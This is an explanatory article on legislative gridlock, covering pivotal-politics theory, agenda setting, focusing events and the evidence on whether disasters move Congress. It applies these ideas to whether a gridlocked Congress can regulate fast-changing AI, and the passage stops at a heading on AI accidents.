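# Can gridlocked legislatures respond to rapid AI change, and what happens when they cannot?

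## What is gridlock, and how does an issue get a legislature's attention?

Gridlock is a legislature's failure to pass a law on an issue its members are seriously considering, because enough actors can block each proposal. Americans use the word mostly for the US Congress, but any legislature can suffer from it if the rules let a minority, a second chamber or a president stop a bill. While gridlock lasts, the existing policy, or status quo, stays in force, even if that policy is to have no law at all. For a new technology such as artificial intelligence (AI), the status quo is mostly older laws written for other purposes.

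Congress passes far fewer laws than it once did. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws between January 2025, when the current Congress convened, and mid-October 2026. Over the past four decades, only the previous Congress had passed fewer by the same point in its term, with 106. The total had reached 149 by December 2, according to USAFacts' *How many laws has Congress passed in its current term?* (2026), which compiles official records. The average for a full two-year term since 1981 is 455. These counts are only a rough guide to gridlock, because they include laws that rename federal buildings and count a huge package the same as a one-line correction. A low count also doesn't show whether lawmakers tried and failed or never tried.

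### From bill to law

In the usual route described in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair picks the few that get a hearing, where witnesses testify, or a markup, where members vote on changes to the text. If a majority of the committee approves the bill, it joins a list of bills that the full chamber may debate, though the chamber may never take it up.

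Congress votes down few bills. Of the 17,500 bills members had introduced by December 2, 2026, USAFacts found that 87.3% had never left committee and only 71 had lost a floor vote in either chamber. Most bills lapse when the two-year Congress ends, and their supporters have to start again with new ones.

In the House, a majority can move quickly. The majority's leaders largely decide which bills reach the floor. Most bills pass under a shortcut that caps debate at 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires support from two-thirds of those voting. For a contested bill, the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority can then pass the bill.

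The Senate has no general rule that lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can therefore keep debate open, or just threaten to, and this tactic is the filibuster. To end one, sixteen senators sign a motion for "cloture". Two days of session later the Senate votes on it, and three-fifths of the chamber, usually 60 senators, must agree. The Senate may then spend up to 30 more hours on the bill before a final vote, which needs only a simple majority. Opponents usually get two chances at this: according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*, they can filibuster the motion to take up the bill and then the bill itself. A bill with 55 firm supporters can thus fail without ever reaching the vote it would win. (Certain budget bills are exempt.)

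Both chambers must agree to the same text, so they either send amended versions back and forth or appoint a joint committee to write a compromise. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override the veto. Congress has overridden about 4% of vetoes since 1789.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026, or H.R. 2347, is a recent example of the last stretch. The Senate passed its own substitute text on November 19, and the House accepted it on December 1 by 249 votes to 176, according to Incumbent's vote tracker, *Where bills stand in the 119th Congress* (2026). The president signed the bill two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Those final two weeks were quick, but the House numbers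 its bills in sequence, and a number as low as 2347 suggests that this one was introduced in 2025. The 249 House votes were 35 short of the 284 needed for an override, so a veto would probably have killed the bill.

Political scientists use the term "pivot" for the lawmaker whose vote decides whether a bill gets past a filibuster or a veto. If all 100 senators were ranked from the bill's strongest supporter to its strongest opponent, the filibuster pivot would be the sixtieth. The pivots' positions make it impossible for any bill to change some existing policies. The range of those policies is called the gridlock interval, and it is the core of the formal account of why legislatures stall. Lawmakers often try to attach a stalled proposal to a must-pass bill, a recurring measure that Congress is very reluctant to let fail, such as the annual defence authorisation.

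### Three kinds of inaction

Outsiders can't easily tell why a legislature has passed nothing on an issue. Lawmakers may be neglecting it, meaning it is not on the agenda, the short list of issues they are giving serious attention at a given time. Nobody has to block a bill on a neglected issue, because no committee chair takes one up.

Gridlock is different because the issue is on the agenda but something blocks each proposal. In the United States, for example, public support for universal background checks on gun buyers was above 90% in 2019 but had not produced a law, according to *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*, a chapter of an open textbook on public administration. A 2013 proposal for wider checks won 54 votes in the Senate but needed 60.

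Lawmakers may also decide to leave an issue alone, perhaps because they expect markets or courts to handle it better. McConnell and ’t Hart (2019), in *Inaction and public policy*, point out that this can be good policy. The standard advice is to wait until an intractable dispute is ripe for settlement, and to avoid a knee-jerk response in a crisis. They divide inaction into five types, which *Understanding why policymakers ‘do nothing’* (2019), a summary from the Australian and New Zealand school of government ANZSOG, lists as calculated, ideological, imposed, reluctant and inadvertent. Calculated and ideological inaction are deliberate, and inadvertent inaction is close to neglect. Gridlock is mostly imposed, because some policymakers want to act and others can stop them.

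These causes of inaction need different remedies. A scandal can end neglect by forcing the issue onto the agenda, but it does much less to end gridlock unless it also changes how a pivot votes. If lawmakers have decided that a law would do harm, someone has to persuade them otherwise.

In practice the categories are hard to tell apart, because a committee chair who dislikes a proposal can leave it off the schedule, which makes the block look like neglect. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) reviews older studies of power in which groups kept awkward disputes off the agenda, either by filling it with lesser matters or by persuading people that the problem was none of the government's business.

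### Attention and Kingdon's three streams

Issues have trouble reaching the agenda partly because legislatures have limited attention. Committees can work on many issues in parallel, but Lewallen (2024), in *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, explains that a decision requires a "serial shift", in which the institution turns from many issues to one at a time while the rest wait. In the Senate, for example, if opponents filibuster both the motion to take up a bill and the bill itself, the waiting days and the 30-hour periods can use up more than a week, so the majority leader has to think the bill is a better use of floor time than whatever it displaces.

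The best-known account of how issues win this competition is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which grew out of research on federal health and transportation policy. Kingdon, a political scientist, described three "streams" that run side by side, each largely at its own pace, rather than a sequence in which officials notice a problem, experts draw up options and lawmakers choose the best one. In his account, major change becomes likely only when the streams meet.

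A town with a dangerous road crossing can illustrate all three streams. In the problem stream, residents and officials come to see the crossing as something the council should fix. Accident figures, complaints, or a single terrible accident may persuade them. Many bad conditions never get this far, because people can live with a danger for years without seeing it as the council's problem.

The policy stream holds the proposals, such as a traffic light, a footbridge or a lower speed limit. Specialists suggest, criticise and rework these ideas, often long before anyone in power is interested. According to Cairney and Zahariadis, an idea is more likely to survive this process if it is technically workable, affordable, and acceptable to specialists, the public and elected politicians. The process takes far longer than a burst of public attention lasts. Some proposals even exist before anyone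 has linked them to a problem, as when an engineer who has always wanted a footbridge uses the accident figures to argue for one.

The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in public mood and pressure from organised groups. A council that ignored the crossing for a decade may take an interest in it a month before an election.

A policy window opens, usually for a short time, when a problem is recognised, a proposal is ready and the political mood is favourable. In the town, this might be the few weeks when parents are angry, the engineer's drawing is finished and the election is near. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs spend their own time and money trying to attach a proposal they favour to a problem while the window is open, but most windows close before anyone succeeds.

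A focusing event can help open one. It is a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time, such as a bus crash at the crossing that leads the evening news. Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events in *After Disaster*. How reliably such events lead to legislation is a separate question. If the crash determines whether the council passes a rule, or what the rule contains, the result is a crisis law.

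Kingdon's scheme is better at describing how a law came about than at predicting the next one. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that researchers use the same terms but define them differently. The scheme was also built to explain how issues reach the agenda, so it doesn't cover how legislatures vote on them. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a later refinement that splits the window in two. In the agenda window a problem and a proposal come together, and in the decision window someone has to gather enough votes to pass the proposal. Gridlock occurs in the decision window, so an issue can get a great deal of public attention and still stall there.

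### What happens when nothing passes

People who want a decision do not have to wait for the legislature. They can take the issue to another venue, meaning any body with authority to decide it, such as an agency, a court or a state government. This is called venue shifting, and the losing side in one venue often starts it.

Existing laws also stay in force, though their effects may change because the world changes and the text does not, which is called policy drift. For example, a parking fine that a city fixed at $20 in 1980 is a much milder punishment today. Some laws, however, expire if the legislature does nothing, because they have a sunset clause that ends them on a set date unless they are renewed.

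In a federal country, a national law can also override state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. The nutrition label on packaged food looks the same in every American state because federal law bars the states from requiring a different one. Preemption gives people who dislike a state's rules a reason to want a national law, even a weak one, and gives people who like those rules a reason to block it.

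### Why AI is a hard case

The most obvious difficulty is speed. The previous Congress sat from January 2023 to January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4 two months after it convened and, before it ended, o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. If lawmakers had written a bill in early 2023 to cover frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, they might have identified them by the computing power used to train them. That bill could have been out of date before the same Congress ended, because much of o1's advantage came from computing power it used while answering, which the bill would not have counted.

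Because windows are short, Kingdon's account suggests having the proposal ready beforehand. That works for the road crossing, because the engineer's drawing stays correct for years. But an AI proposal that has taken years to become acceptable to everybody may describe systems that companies no longer build. This problem is greatest for rules that define which models they cover or which tests those models must pass, and smaller for rules that depend little on the technology, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

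Expertise is another difficulty. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of Congress's own policy knowledge lies in its committees, whose members often serve for many years and come to know a subject well. That suits subjects that change slowly. But the people who know what a frontier model can do, and how to test it, mostly work for the companies that train such models, since few others can afford the computing power. Lawmakers must therefore learn about the technology largely from the firms they would be regulating. Those firms have good reason to present information in their own favor, though their employees may also be the first to notice a danger.

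Companies may influence legislation well before any vote. Signé reports Khanal and colleagues' (2025) argument that large technology companies now work in all three of Kingdon's streams at once, by drawing attention to some AI problems over others, presenting their own platforms as the solution, and paying for lobbying and research. Public opinion is a counterweight, though perhaps an uneven one. In a study of social media and Congress that Signé also reviews, Schiff (2024) found that public attention to AI led lawmakers' attention when people discussed its economic effects, but found no such influence when they discussed its ethics. AI may therefore reach the agenda more easily as an economic issue than as an ethical one.

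## Why do legislatures stall even when most members want a law?

A filibuster or a veto can stop a bill that most members support. Keith Krehbiel, a political scientist at Stanford, built a theory of lawmaking on these two obstacles in *Pivotal Politics* (1998). In his account, a bill's fate depends on the pivots, the members whose votes are needed to end a filibuster or override a veto, rather than on a simple majority. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of the book, Krehbiel argued that gridlock is normal even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Many commentators at the time instead blamed divided government, in which one party holds the presidency and the other controls at least one chamber.

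### A worked example

Krehbiel treats lawmaking as a game with four moves, listed in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on his book. The median legislator, whose views fall in the middle of the chamber, proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. The filibuster pivot decides whether the bill can come to a vote. The president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can try to override a veto.

Suppose 100 senators stand at positions 1 to 100 according to how much AI regulation they want, with senator 1 wanting the least. The president stands at 20, and the House has the same spread of views as the Senate. Laws and bills also have positions on this scale, and each lawmaker prefers whichever policy is closer to their own position.

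In a simple example, 100 senators are numbered from the one who wants the least regulation to the one who wants the most, and the current law is at 40, the level senator 40 prefers. Sixty senators, numbers 41 to 100, want stricter rules, but the president finds 40 too strict and will veto anything higher. An override takes 67 votes, so it needs senators 34 to 100. Senator 34 is therefore the pivot, and because senator 34 prefers 40 to anything higher, the law can't become stricter.

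The law can't be weakened either. The president would sign a weaker one, but the senators who like the current law can filibuster it. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and even the 60 senators who want the least regulation include senator 60, who prefers 40 to anything below it. The same reasoning applies to every position from 34 to 60, which is the gridlock interval in this example.

AI progress could make the same law work as if it stood at 25, perhaps because new systems fall outside its definitions. Senator 34 would then be nine points from the law and eight from a bill at 42, so senators 34 to 100 would all prefer the bill. That makes 67 votes, exactly enough to override a veto. The table shows this case beside some others.

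| Where the law now stands | Proposed bill | Senators who prefer the bill | Votes needed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 50 | 55 | 67 (veto) | Fails |
| 40 | 41 | 60 | 67 (veto) | Fails |
| 25 | 42 | 67 | 67 (veto) | Passes |
| 25 | 50 | 63 | 67 (veto) | Fails |
| 33 | 34 | 67 | 67 (veto) | Passes |
| 70 | 51 | 60 | 60 (filibuster) | Passes |

How far Congress can restore a weakened law depends heavily on how fast the law weakened. After a sudden fall to 25, Congress can raise the law to 42, which is higher than where it started. If the law weakens one point at a time, Congress cannot strengthen it until it slips to 33, and then can only raise it to 34. A law that began at 60 could lose 26 points this way, and Congress could not restore any of them.

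Elections can also move the pivots, though perhaps less than voters expect. If a president at 80 replaced the one at 20, the law at 40 would no longer face a veto, but a bill to strengthen it would still need 60 votes. Senator 41 would become the pivot, so the law could rise only to 41. *The Dysfunctional Congress* (Binder, 2015) describes presidents whose party controlled Congress but who couldn't win over the filibuster pivot, including Bill Clinton with a large stimulus bill in 1993 and George W. Bush with his plan to privatise Social Security in 2005.

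### What the model assumes

Binder points out that the result holds only if lawmakers' disagreements fall along a single line and their votes reflect what they actually want. The basic model also leaves out parties, so in it a senator never votes against a bill just to deny the other side a win.

The example also assumes that lawmakers agree about what the law now does. Suppose that senators 34 to 40 believe the law still works as it did when it stood at 40. They compare the bill at 42 with a law at 40, prefer the law, and vote no. The bill gets 60 votes, which is enough to end a filibuster but not to override the president's veto, so it fails. Seven mistaken senators out of 100 are enough to bring the gridlock back. Anyone can look up how much inflation has reduced the value of a minimum wage. Nobody publishes a similar figure for how much of an AI law still works, and the companies that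 know most about this may prefer that Congress leave the law alone.

Critics most often attack the assumption of a single line. On a line, every gain for one side is a loss for the other. Curry and Lee (2026) argue in *Congress as Problem Solver* that real negotiators often escape this by changing what a bill covers. In March 2020 the Senate's Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, proposed about $1 trillion in pandemic relief. Democrats wanted more for workers, hospitals and state governments. The negotiators put both parties' priorities into one bill, the CARES Act, which grew to $2.2 trillion. That December they instead dropped the aid to states that Republicans most opposed and the shield against pandemic lawsuits that Democrats most opposed.

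An AI bill could work the same way, for instance by pairing research money with testing rules. But each added subject also gives somebody a new reason to object.

The example also spreads senators evenly, but a polarised Senate has few members in the middle. Suppose instead that 53 senators stand near 20 and 47 near 80. The thirty-fourth senator is now near 20 and the sixtieth near 80, so the gridlock interval runs from about 20 to about 80. The law that slipped from 40 to 25 would stay there. *Legislating in Polarized Times* (Binder, 2018) illustrates the same problem with the 51st and 60th senators. When the two held similar positions, a majority could win over the sixtieth with a small amendment, but today it might have to give up most of what it wanted.

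### Veto players and committee turf

The filibuster and the veto are American examples of a general obstacle to changing policy. George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) compares political systems by counting the actors who must agree before policy can change. According to its publisher, Princeton University Press, the book shows that policy becomes harder to change as the number of these actors grows or as their views move further apart.

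Gridlock depends on where veto players stand as well as how many there are. In the worked example, an extra veto player at 50 would change nothing, because the pivots at 34 and 60 already block everything that player would block. But if the House had more opponents of regulation than the Senate, so that its own override pivot stood at 25, the weakened law at 25 would be stuck again, even with 67 senators ready to fix it.

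Tsebelis also considered who gains power when laws become difficult to pass. According to the Independent Institute's review of his book, he predicted that changes to the European Union's treaties would make policy harder to alter and so leave more power with appointed officials and courts.

Committees are another obstacle, especially on a new subject that no committee yet controls. King (1994) studied hearings that the House Commerce Committee held from 1947 to 1990 and found that committees gain jurisdiction mostly through precedent. Once the House has sent a committee one bill on a subject, the committee has a claim to the next. The formal reorganisations of 1946, 1974 and 1980 did much less to determine jurisdiction. Baumgartner, Jones and MacLeod (2000), in *The Evolution of Legislative Jurisdictions*, studied hearings across Congress and found that the boundaries between committees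 blurred as new issues arrived.

AI crosses many committee boundaries. In the House, a single bill on copyright, export controls and consumer protection could go to the Judiciary, Foreign Affairs, and Energy and Commerce committees. Each chair could hold it back, and each would have a reason to write a rival version, because the committee that writes the first AI law has the best claim to write the next one.

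Disputes of this kind can delay a bill even when both sides want one. After the 2020 election, members of both parties agreed that Congress should repair the 1887 law on counting electoral votes. According to Curry and Lee, members of the House committee investigating the January 6 attack thought they should lead, while senators thought the committee had already made agreement harder. One House member called the Senate's text "not remotely sufficient" but declined to explain why. The reform passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package, after more than a year of Senate negotiations. Krehbiel's model cannot explain this sort of delay because it assumes lawmakers care only about the final policy, not who writes it.

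### How much gridlock is there?

If the pivots matter as much as Krehbiel thinks, divided government should make little difference to how many major laws pass. David Mayhew had already reported this in *Divided We Govern* (1991). He listed 267 major laws from 1946 to 1990, using journalists' judgements at the time and policy specialists' judgements in hindsight. An average of about 12.8 passed per Congress when one party controlled both branches, and 11.7 when control was divided.

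Other researchers have found a larger effect. Howell, Adler and colleagues, in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, argue that Mayhew missed it because he combined series of laws that behave differently. They sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance and found that divided government reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%. The Niskanen Center describes work by Benjamin Schneer on a longer period that also finds a reduction, but of only a few landmark laws per term.

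Researchers disagree about the effect of divided government partly because some count all laws together, while others separate bills by whether the president supported them. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones 2001) cites a study by Edwards, Barrett and Peake (1997), which found that more of the bills the president opposed failed under divided government, but no more of those the president supported.

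Binder's *Stalemate* (2003) measures gridlock as the percentage of salient issues on the agenda still unresolved when a Congress ends, since a list of laws can't show what Congress failed to do. Binder read the unsigned editorials in the *New York Times* to identify the issues before each Congress. In the later version of the measure, an issue counted as salient if the paper wrote about it at least four times. Binder then used news reports and congressional documents to determine whether Congress and the president had acted.

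*Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) extended the scores to cover 1947 to 2012. The share of salient issues ending in deadlock rose over the period and reached 71% in 2011–12, roughly level with 1999–2000. It was only 34% in 2001–02, the Congress of the September 11 attacks. Binder found more deadlock when the parties were further apart and when the House and Senate disagreed. Divided control seemed to increase deadlock too, but the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, largely because of the 2003–04 Congress. Republicans controlled both branches then, yet 60% of salient issues ended in deadlock, against an average of 40% under unified control since the war.

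These scores depend on one newspaper's judgment of which issues matter. Binder also scored Congress generously, counting a two-year highway law as a success although it left the long-term funding problem unsolved. Public attention seems to help a little. Issues that drew the most editorials deadlocked about 43% of the time, compared with about 54% for those that drew only one, but the margins of error overlap. The series in Binder's 2018 chart ends in 2016, before AI regulation became a major subject in Congress.

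Curry and Lee are more optimistic. They find that over the past 50 years, the average bill that became law won 77 votes in the Senate and 78% of the House, and that this changed little as the parties polarised. *The Limits of Party* (2020), which their 2026 article updates, also lists majority parties' stated priorities, drawn from leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for them. Of the 312 priorities between 1985 and 2024, 152 became law. Only 14% of those 152 passed without significant support from the minority party, and in more than half of them the majority began with a partisan proposal and then backed down.

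The high vote totals are weak evidence against gridlock because they describe only the bills that passed. If a bill needs 60 votes, those that become law will have broad support and the rest will disappear from the sample. Curry and Lee's own list also suggests gridlock, since 160 of the 312 priorities, or 51%, failed even though the majority party had chosen them. That rate is not far from many of Binder's scores. In an article for the Niskanen Center, Curry and Lee wrote that legislation now passes by large bipartisan majorities "or not at all".

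Krehbiel's account suggests that sponsors should need to satisfy only the pivot. Curry and Lee add to it by arguing that cohesive parties make it very hard to win over just enough members of the other side. In their updated list, 83% of the majority's successes were endorsed by at least one top leader of the minority party. A deal with the minority's leaders may therefore help an AI bill more than the support of a few moderates.

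The main dispute is whether deadlock has worsened. Binder sees it rising, while Curry and Lee find no trend in how majorities succeed and point to the volume of legislation. Roll Call (2022) calculated that the average Congress enacted about 828 bills in the 1950s and 339 in the decade before the article, but that the average length of a law had grown from 2.3 pages to 29. Leaders now bundle many measures together. The Congress of 2023–24 passed more than 200 bills on their own and about 200 more inside larger packages, according to UVA Today's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*. The falling count of laws therefore exaggerates the decline. But Congress can pass a thousand-page spending package and still be completely deadlocked on AI, and Curry and Lee accept that stalemate prevails on some important issues.

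Neither measure shows whether the public wanted the bills that failed. *Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) compares what Congress did on 103 prominent issues from 2006 to 2022 with large national surveys. Congress did what most people wanted on 55% of them, and most of the mismatches were popular bills that didn't pass. The House was more likely to pass a bill if the public liked it, but public support made no difference in the Senate. Nearly half of the issues never got a vote in a chamber that had to approve them, overwhelmingly the Senate. But unpopular bills fared even worse than popular ones, so weakening the filibuster would probably let more of both through.

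## Do disasters and scandals move legislatures to act?

Disasters have broken some deadlocks in Congress but not others. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. According to Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), the public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 had results that were much less concrete.

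### What counts as a focusing event

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes Birkland's full definition of a focusing event, which is broader than the everyday idea of a disaster because it can include a near miss. The event may do harm or only reveal that harm could come later, but the harm must affect or threaten a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at the same time, so officials and companies have little time to contain the news.

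Birkland calls these "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract. Most disasters bring a brief rise in news coverage and official concern. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom opens a policy window, and that windows tend to open after a place or its neighbours have had several.

Slow crises don't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event well. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not one, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm spread over months and across the world. It still had a profound effect on Congress's agenda. Harm from AI could be sudden or gradual. A cyberattack that shut down a region's hospitals overnight would fit Birkland's definition, while lawmakers would learn of a gradual loss of entry-level jobs through a series of statistics.

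### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

Birkland found that each of the four kinds of disaster led to different politics, depending largely on who was ready to make use of it. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for work on earthquake safety. In 1977 Congress set up a national programme to study earthquake prediction and ways of reducing damage, partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska in 1964 and San Fernando in 1971. The six years between the San Fernando earthquake and the law suggest that the specialists' persistence mattered as much as the earthquakes. Hurricanes had no comparable group of advocates, and Birkland's model fits them less well than earthquakes, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Agenda Setting in the Policy Process*.

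After a natural disaster, Congress finds it much easier to pay for relief than for prevention. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) describes how members won votes for relief bills by adding aid for earlier disasters elsewhere. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the federal government spent less than 2% as much on its main grants for reducing future damage as it did on general disaster relief. States qualified for those grants only after a disaster had struck. Rebuilding is the best time to move houses off a flood plain, but that is when residents and local officials are least interested in the next flood.

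The difference makes sense in terms of gridlock. Almost any member may need relief money for their constituents one day, so few have a reason to block it. Prevention puts costs on particular people, such as developers who want to build near the coast, and they have good reason to resist.

The Alaska oil spill and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident both happened in fields with organised groups on each side. Birkland says their results differed because the damage in Alaska was visible, while the effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, and because the debate over nuclear power was already highly polarised. Two accidents are too few to show which factor mattered more. But they do qualify the idea that an event has the most effect where an organised policy community can use it, since two hostile camps within that community may cancel each other out.

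### The issue-attention cycle

Advocates also have little time. The economist Anthony Downs described how concern rises and falls in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article that Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. Downs divided the cycle into five stages:

1. A bad condition exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are often worse at this stage than later.
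2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. They also learn that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit many of them, as smog comes from cars.
4. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened and others get bored. By then a newer issue is usually in its second stage.
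5. The issue drifts out of the centre of attention, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought problems were most likely to go through this cycle if they hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and were not exciting enough to hold attention. Much of the present harm from AI has the first two features. Voice-cloning fraud, for instance, hurts a small number of people, while voice cloning itself is useful to many others.

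If Downs is right, supporters of a bill have the best chance during the second stage, before the public has counted the cost. They may miss that chance in a legislature where one determined opponent can delay a bill for weeks. But any agency or programme that the government creates in the second stage tends to outlast public attention. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed after poverty had faded as a central issue.

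Downs offered no measurements, so Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea of an issue-attention cycle in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They counted 2,071 times that the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for these changes, during or just after the height of public concern. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations rose from 38% of the changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s, which fits Downs's claim that institutions outlast the excitement.

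Peters and Hogwood also found that activity in five areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. The five exclude housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but shows no such rise in their figures. Data by decade cannot show a cycle that may last a few months, and presidents can reorganise agencies without a new law. The test is therefore better evidence of what government does after a surge of interest than of whether the surge leads Congress to pass a bill.

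### Long stability and sudden bursts

Over longer periods, policy tends to stay almost the same for years and then change a great deal at once. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones found this pattern, which they called punctuated equilibrium, by following issues such as civilian nuclear power, smoking and car safety over decades. In their account, a small circle of officials, specialists and companies can run a policy area for years while most politicians ignore it. The circle loses control when its opponents change how people see the issue and bring in new participants, often from another venue.

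Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, tested the idea with decades of records from the United States, Denmark and Belgium. They sorted bills, hearings, news stories, spending and other activities by topic and measured how much each topic's share changed from year to year. If governments responded in proportion to problems, these changes should form a bell curve, because a country has thousands of problems that mostly get better or worse independently. The actual distributions had more tiny changes and more enormous ones than a bell curve would, and fewer in between.

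Some researchers compare legislative change to an earthquake. Friction holds two plates in place while pressure builds, and the eventual slip is much larger than the last small push would explain. In a legislature, the rules that let people block a bill provide the friction. A disaster may be only the last push, which would help explain why similar disasters have such different results.

A statistic called L-kurtosis measures how far a distribution has this shape. Some of their US figures are below.

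| Activity | L-kurtosis |
| --- | --- |
| Bell curve, for comparison | 0.12 |
| Bills introduced in the House | 0.21 |
| Laws passed | 0.25 |
| *New York Times* stories | 0.28 |
| House hearings | 0.33 |
| Spending authority by budget category | 0.48 |
| Total annual federal spending | 0.54 |

Every activity changes more unevenly than a bell curve would predict. Baumgartner and colleagues also predicted that unevenness would grow as an issue moved from elections and news, through bills and hearings, to budgets, since each step requires more people to agree. In the United States, budgets fit the prediction well, but the earlier steps don't. Unevenness averages 0.26 both for the four series on elections and news and for the seven on bills, hearings, laws and other decisions. The number of laws on a topic changes no more unevenly than the number of newspaper stories about it. These figures count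 laws without measuring how much each one changed policy, so they may miss much of what gridlock does.

The pattern is not limited to the US Congress. *A general empirical law of public budgets* reports that it holds in both parliamentary and presidential systems. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that attention usually rises more abruptly than it falls, which resembles Downs's account of programmes that outlive public interest.

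### Mass shootings and gun laws

Mass shootings are an unusually good test of whether attention leads to new laws, because they happen often enough to compare and legislatures don't choose their timing. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2020) examines more than 20,000 firearm bills from the 50 states between 1990 and 2014, of which nearly 3,200 became law. It compares states that had a mass shooting with states that hadn't, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

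A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced over the next year in the state where it happened by about 15%, a large response to a small share of gun deaths. In slides on their study, Poliquin, Luca and Malhotra counted 940 deaths in public mass shootings from 1989 to 2014, about 0.1% of all firearm deaths. Suicides made up 55% and ordinary homicides 40%.

Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on the laws passed by Democratic legislatures or on the number of laws tightening restrictions. Lawmakers can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, since one who believes armed citizens stop attackers will see a shooting as a reason to let more people carry guns.

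One possible explanation is that gun-rights advocates were better organised. Schofield (2022) reports in the *South Seattle Emerald* that the researchers suggested these advocates were more likely than their opponents to write to officials or give money to a lobbying group. That would fit Birkland's view that an event helps whoever is ready to use it. Schofield also notes that the researchers could not separate the effect of shootings from that of news coverage, because larger shootings are followed by both more coverage and more bills.

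The study counts a minor law the same as a major one, and a finding of no significant effect may mean only that the effect was too small to detect. It also ends in 2014, so it misses Florida's response to the Parkland shooting. In March 2018, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous, three weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school there. Poliquin later told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected advocates of gun control to be better organised and better prepared with specific policies each time the issue made news.

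Congress was another exception. On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. On June 25, President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, the most important federal gun-control law in almost thirty years. It requires extra checks on buyers under 21, gives states money for programmes that remove guns from dangerous people, and funds mental-health care and school safety.

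The killing of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012 had received at least as much attention as Uvalde, but the 2013 proposal it prompted for wider background checks won only 54 Senate votes. The 2022 bill won 65, although Democrats held five fewer seats. Its negotiators had left out universal background checks and added spending that Republicans could support. Mitch McConnell, then the Republican minority leader, voted for it, which fits Curry and Lee's finding that successful bills usually have the support of a leader of the opposing party. Uvalde probably explains why the Senate acted when it did, but the bill's narrower content better explains how it got past the filibuster although the 2013 proposal had not.

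### Stories, expert information and AI

Advocates can also try to get lawmakers' attention without a disaster. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment on whether stories or expert information about AI are better at getting that attention. They ran it in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few state lawmakers had worked on AI.

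Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information about AI or, as a control, background on the think tank. It also presented AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. They then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on links to further material, registered for a webinar or attended it.

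Stories and expert information each raised engagement by roughly 30% compared with the control email, even though the subject is technical. This is a relative increase in clicks, which take little effort and may not lead to votes. But the result suggests that a vivid account of one victim could compete with a technical briefing for a legislator's time, even when the harm it describes is rare.

Whether attention leads to law may depend on how partisan the issue already is. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) examines this question for AI with a survey of 129 state legislators and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. If that changes, AI could resemble nuclear power in 1979, when an accident happened after people had already taken sides.

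### Would an AI accident bring regulation?

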